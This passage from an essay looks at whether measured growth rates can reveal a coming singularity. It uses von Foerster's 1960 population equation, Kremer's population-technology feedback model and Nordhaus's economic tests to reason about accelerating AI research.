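With an r of 1.1, the percentage growth rate rises by 12% while efficiency triples. METR's interval for the recent pace at Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, so such an estimate would be too uncertain to reveal a 12% change. Published estimates of the return to research span much wider ranges than the table does.

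The three-year forecasts in the middle column differ by a factor of about three for r between 0.9 and 1.1, even though efficiency eventually becomes infinite at 1.05 and 1.1 but not at 0.9 or 1. So measurements that can't identify singular growth can still support a useful short-term forecast, at least near the threshold.

Local evidence also has some bearing on the longer run. Ord counts an elasticity above 1 as evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as evidence against it. He would add evidence on how the elasticity has been changing, and on how quickly and how far generation times can fall. Evidence on generation times seems the most promising, because a laboratory can simply record when each round begins and ends.

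Some apparent singularities would mean very little. Suppose an AI system makes four mistakes per 100 hours of work this year, then three, two, one and none in the following years. The average time between mistakes rises from 25 hours to 33, 50, 100 and then infinity, even though the mistake rate falls by the same amount each year. METR's time horizon behaves similarly. An infinite time horizon would mean that AI had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test suite, but it might still be poor at other kinds of thinking. Choosing a logarithmic scale, by contrast, can't create or remove a singularity.

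People who use the standard equation can accept nearly all of this. They don't believe capability will become infinite, and Ord agrees that their models only need to fit for a while. Exponential growth describes the early spread of many things that later level off, and a hyperbola could likewise be accurate for a few years. Capability might grow enormously in those years, as in the example where rounds shrink for 50 months. Ord also warns that ruling out a singularity wouldn't make AI research safe. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

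### Infinite people by Friday

The best-known forecast of singular growth fell due on 13 November 2026. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since ancient times. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the result as

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

which goes to infinity late in 2026. This is almost exactly the standard equation with r = 2. The day itself was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The biologist Joel Cohen, whom Gibbs (2026) interviewed for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, points out that the fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way.

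The curve remained credible for decades, and in 1987 Umpleby published an article entitled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. In Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern dates the failure to about 1993, when the population began to fall behind the forecast. But *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s.

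Both dates make sense if one refers to population size and the other to the population's growth rate. The next table compares the formula with figures from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

| Decade | Yearly growth in the formula | Actual yearly growth | Population at the end in the formula | Actual population at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.60% | 2.02% | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
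| 1970s | 1.91% | 1.86% | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1980s | 2.38% | 1.81% | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |

Hyperbolic growth requires a growth rate that keeps rising, but the population's growth rate stopped rising after the 1960s. The population stayed above the hyperbolic curve for another two decades because it was already above the curve when that period began. The formula gave more than 25 billion people by 2020, as Newkey-Burden (2026) notes in *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, but the real number was below 8 billion. Watching the growth rate would have given much earlier warning than comparing population totals.

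Cohen says the forecast failed because it left out the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children. According to MacEachern, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster may not have been surprised. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and describes it as tongue-in-cheek. In this account, von Foerster wanted people to control population growth before the planet's limits did, and he expected extrapolation from past data to fail for systems that regulate themselves.

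Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the fit with data up to 2023. He plotted one divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity, much like the 1/M plot for a reactor. From about 1800 the points lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, but the most recent points bend away from it and stay above zero. Yakovenko dates the bend to after 2000, although his hyperbola is already a billion people too high in 1990, when it gives 6.3 billion. Extending the line can therefore show where a trend is heading, but not whether the system will get there.

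In Yakovenko's fit to earlier data, population growth before about 1700 followed a slower curve that would have reached infinity in 3130. He attributes the switch to a faster curve to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. A forecaster with perfect data up to 1700 would have missed the later curve's singularity date by 1,100 years, because the process itself changed. His forecast that population will peak in 2030 also deserves some caution, since the formula he chose for the bend always puts the peak at the date of the avoided singularity.

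### Why population growth sped up, and why it stopped

Von Foerster explained his curve only loosely, and Kremer supplied a feedback loop to account for it. More people have more ideas, and since everyone can use the same idea, technology improves at a rate proportional to the population. Better technology feeds more people. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which again gives r = 2.

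The model fits the broad pattern of history. Kremer's figures show that the population grew by about 0.0003% a year one million years ago, 0.6% around 1800 and 2% in the 1960s. He also found that, among societies with no technological contact with one another, those with larger initial populations had faster growth in technology and population. That comparison is stronger evidence for the loop than a fitted curve because it tests the proposed cause.

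Kremer acknowledged that his simplest model could not reproduce the recent slowdown. In a more general version, rising incomes eventually lead people to have fewer children, and the acceleration ends. New ideas no longer led to more people, though more people may still have produced more ideas. Fertility doesn't determine the number of copies of an AI model, so this limit has no direct counterpart in AI research. But the example shows that a feedback loop that ran for thousands of years can stop within decades when one link changes.

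Critics question whether the earlier acceleration was as regular as Kremer thought. The essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* tests the claim that, until the 20th century, economic growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the world economy. One alternative is that growth sped up in a few separate episodes, such as the arrival of farming and industry, with no steady acceleration in between. Ancient population estimates are too uncertain to rule this out, and the change of regime that Yakovenko identifies around 1700 gives it some support.

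Strict proportionality isn't necessary for a singularity, though. Kremer considered an extreme case in which each invention adds a constant amount to technology instead of a constant percentage. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size to the power of about 2/3, which makes r about 1.67, and the modeled population still reaches infinity in finite time. The idea of separate episodes challenges extrapolation more seriously, because it leaves no single curve to extend. But it doesn't rule out another episode, which AI could cause.

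### Looking for signs in the whole economy

The economist William Nordhaus asked what statistics would look like as a singularity approached. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) built a growth model in which the outcome depends mainly on how easily information can replace conventional inputs. Economists ask the same kind of question about labour and compute in AI research. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. A journal published the final version as Nordhaus (2021).

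A forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarises six tests from that version. One looks at productivity growth, which should keep speeding up before a singularity but had been slowing. Another looks at the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, which should approach 100% if machines and software can easily replace people and keep getting more plentiful. On the post's reading, the tests together suggest no singularity before 2100.

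The tests are well suited to detecting a singularity that builds up slowly through the whole economy. They came out before the recent speed-up in AI, and repeating them with newer data could still miss fast feedback within a few companies. Suppose an industry makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year. In its first year it adds a tenth of a percentage point to economic growth, too little to stand out from ordinary fluctuations. If it kept doubling for ten years, it would be about as large as the whole economy was at the start.
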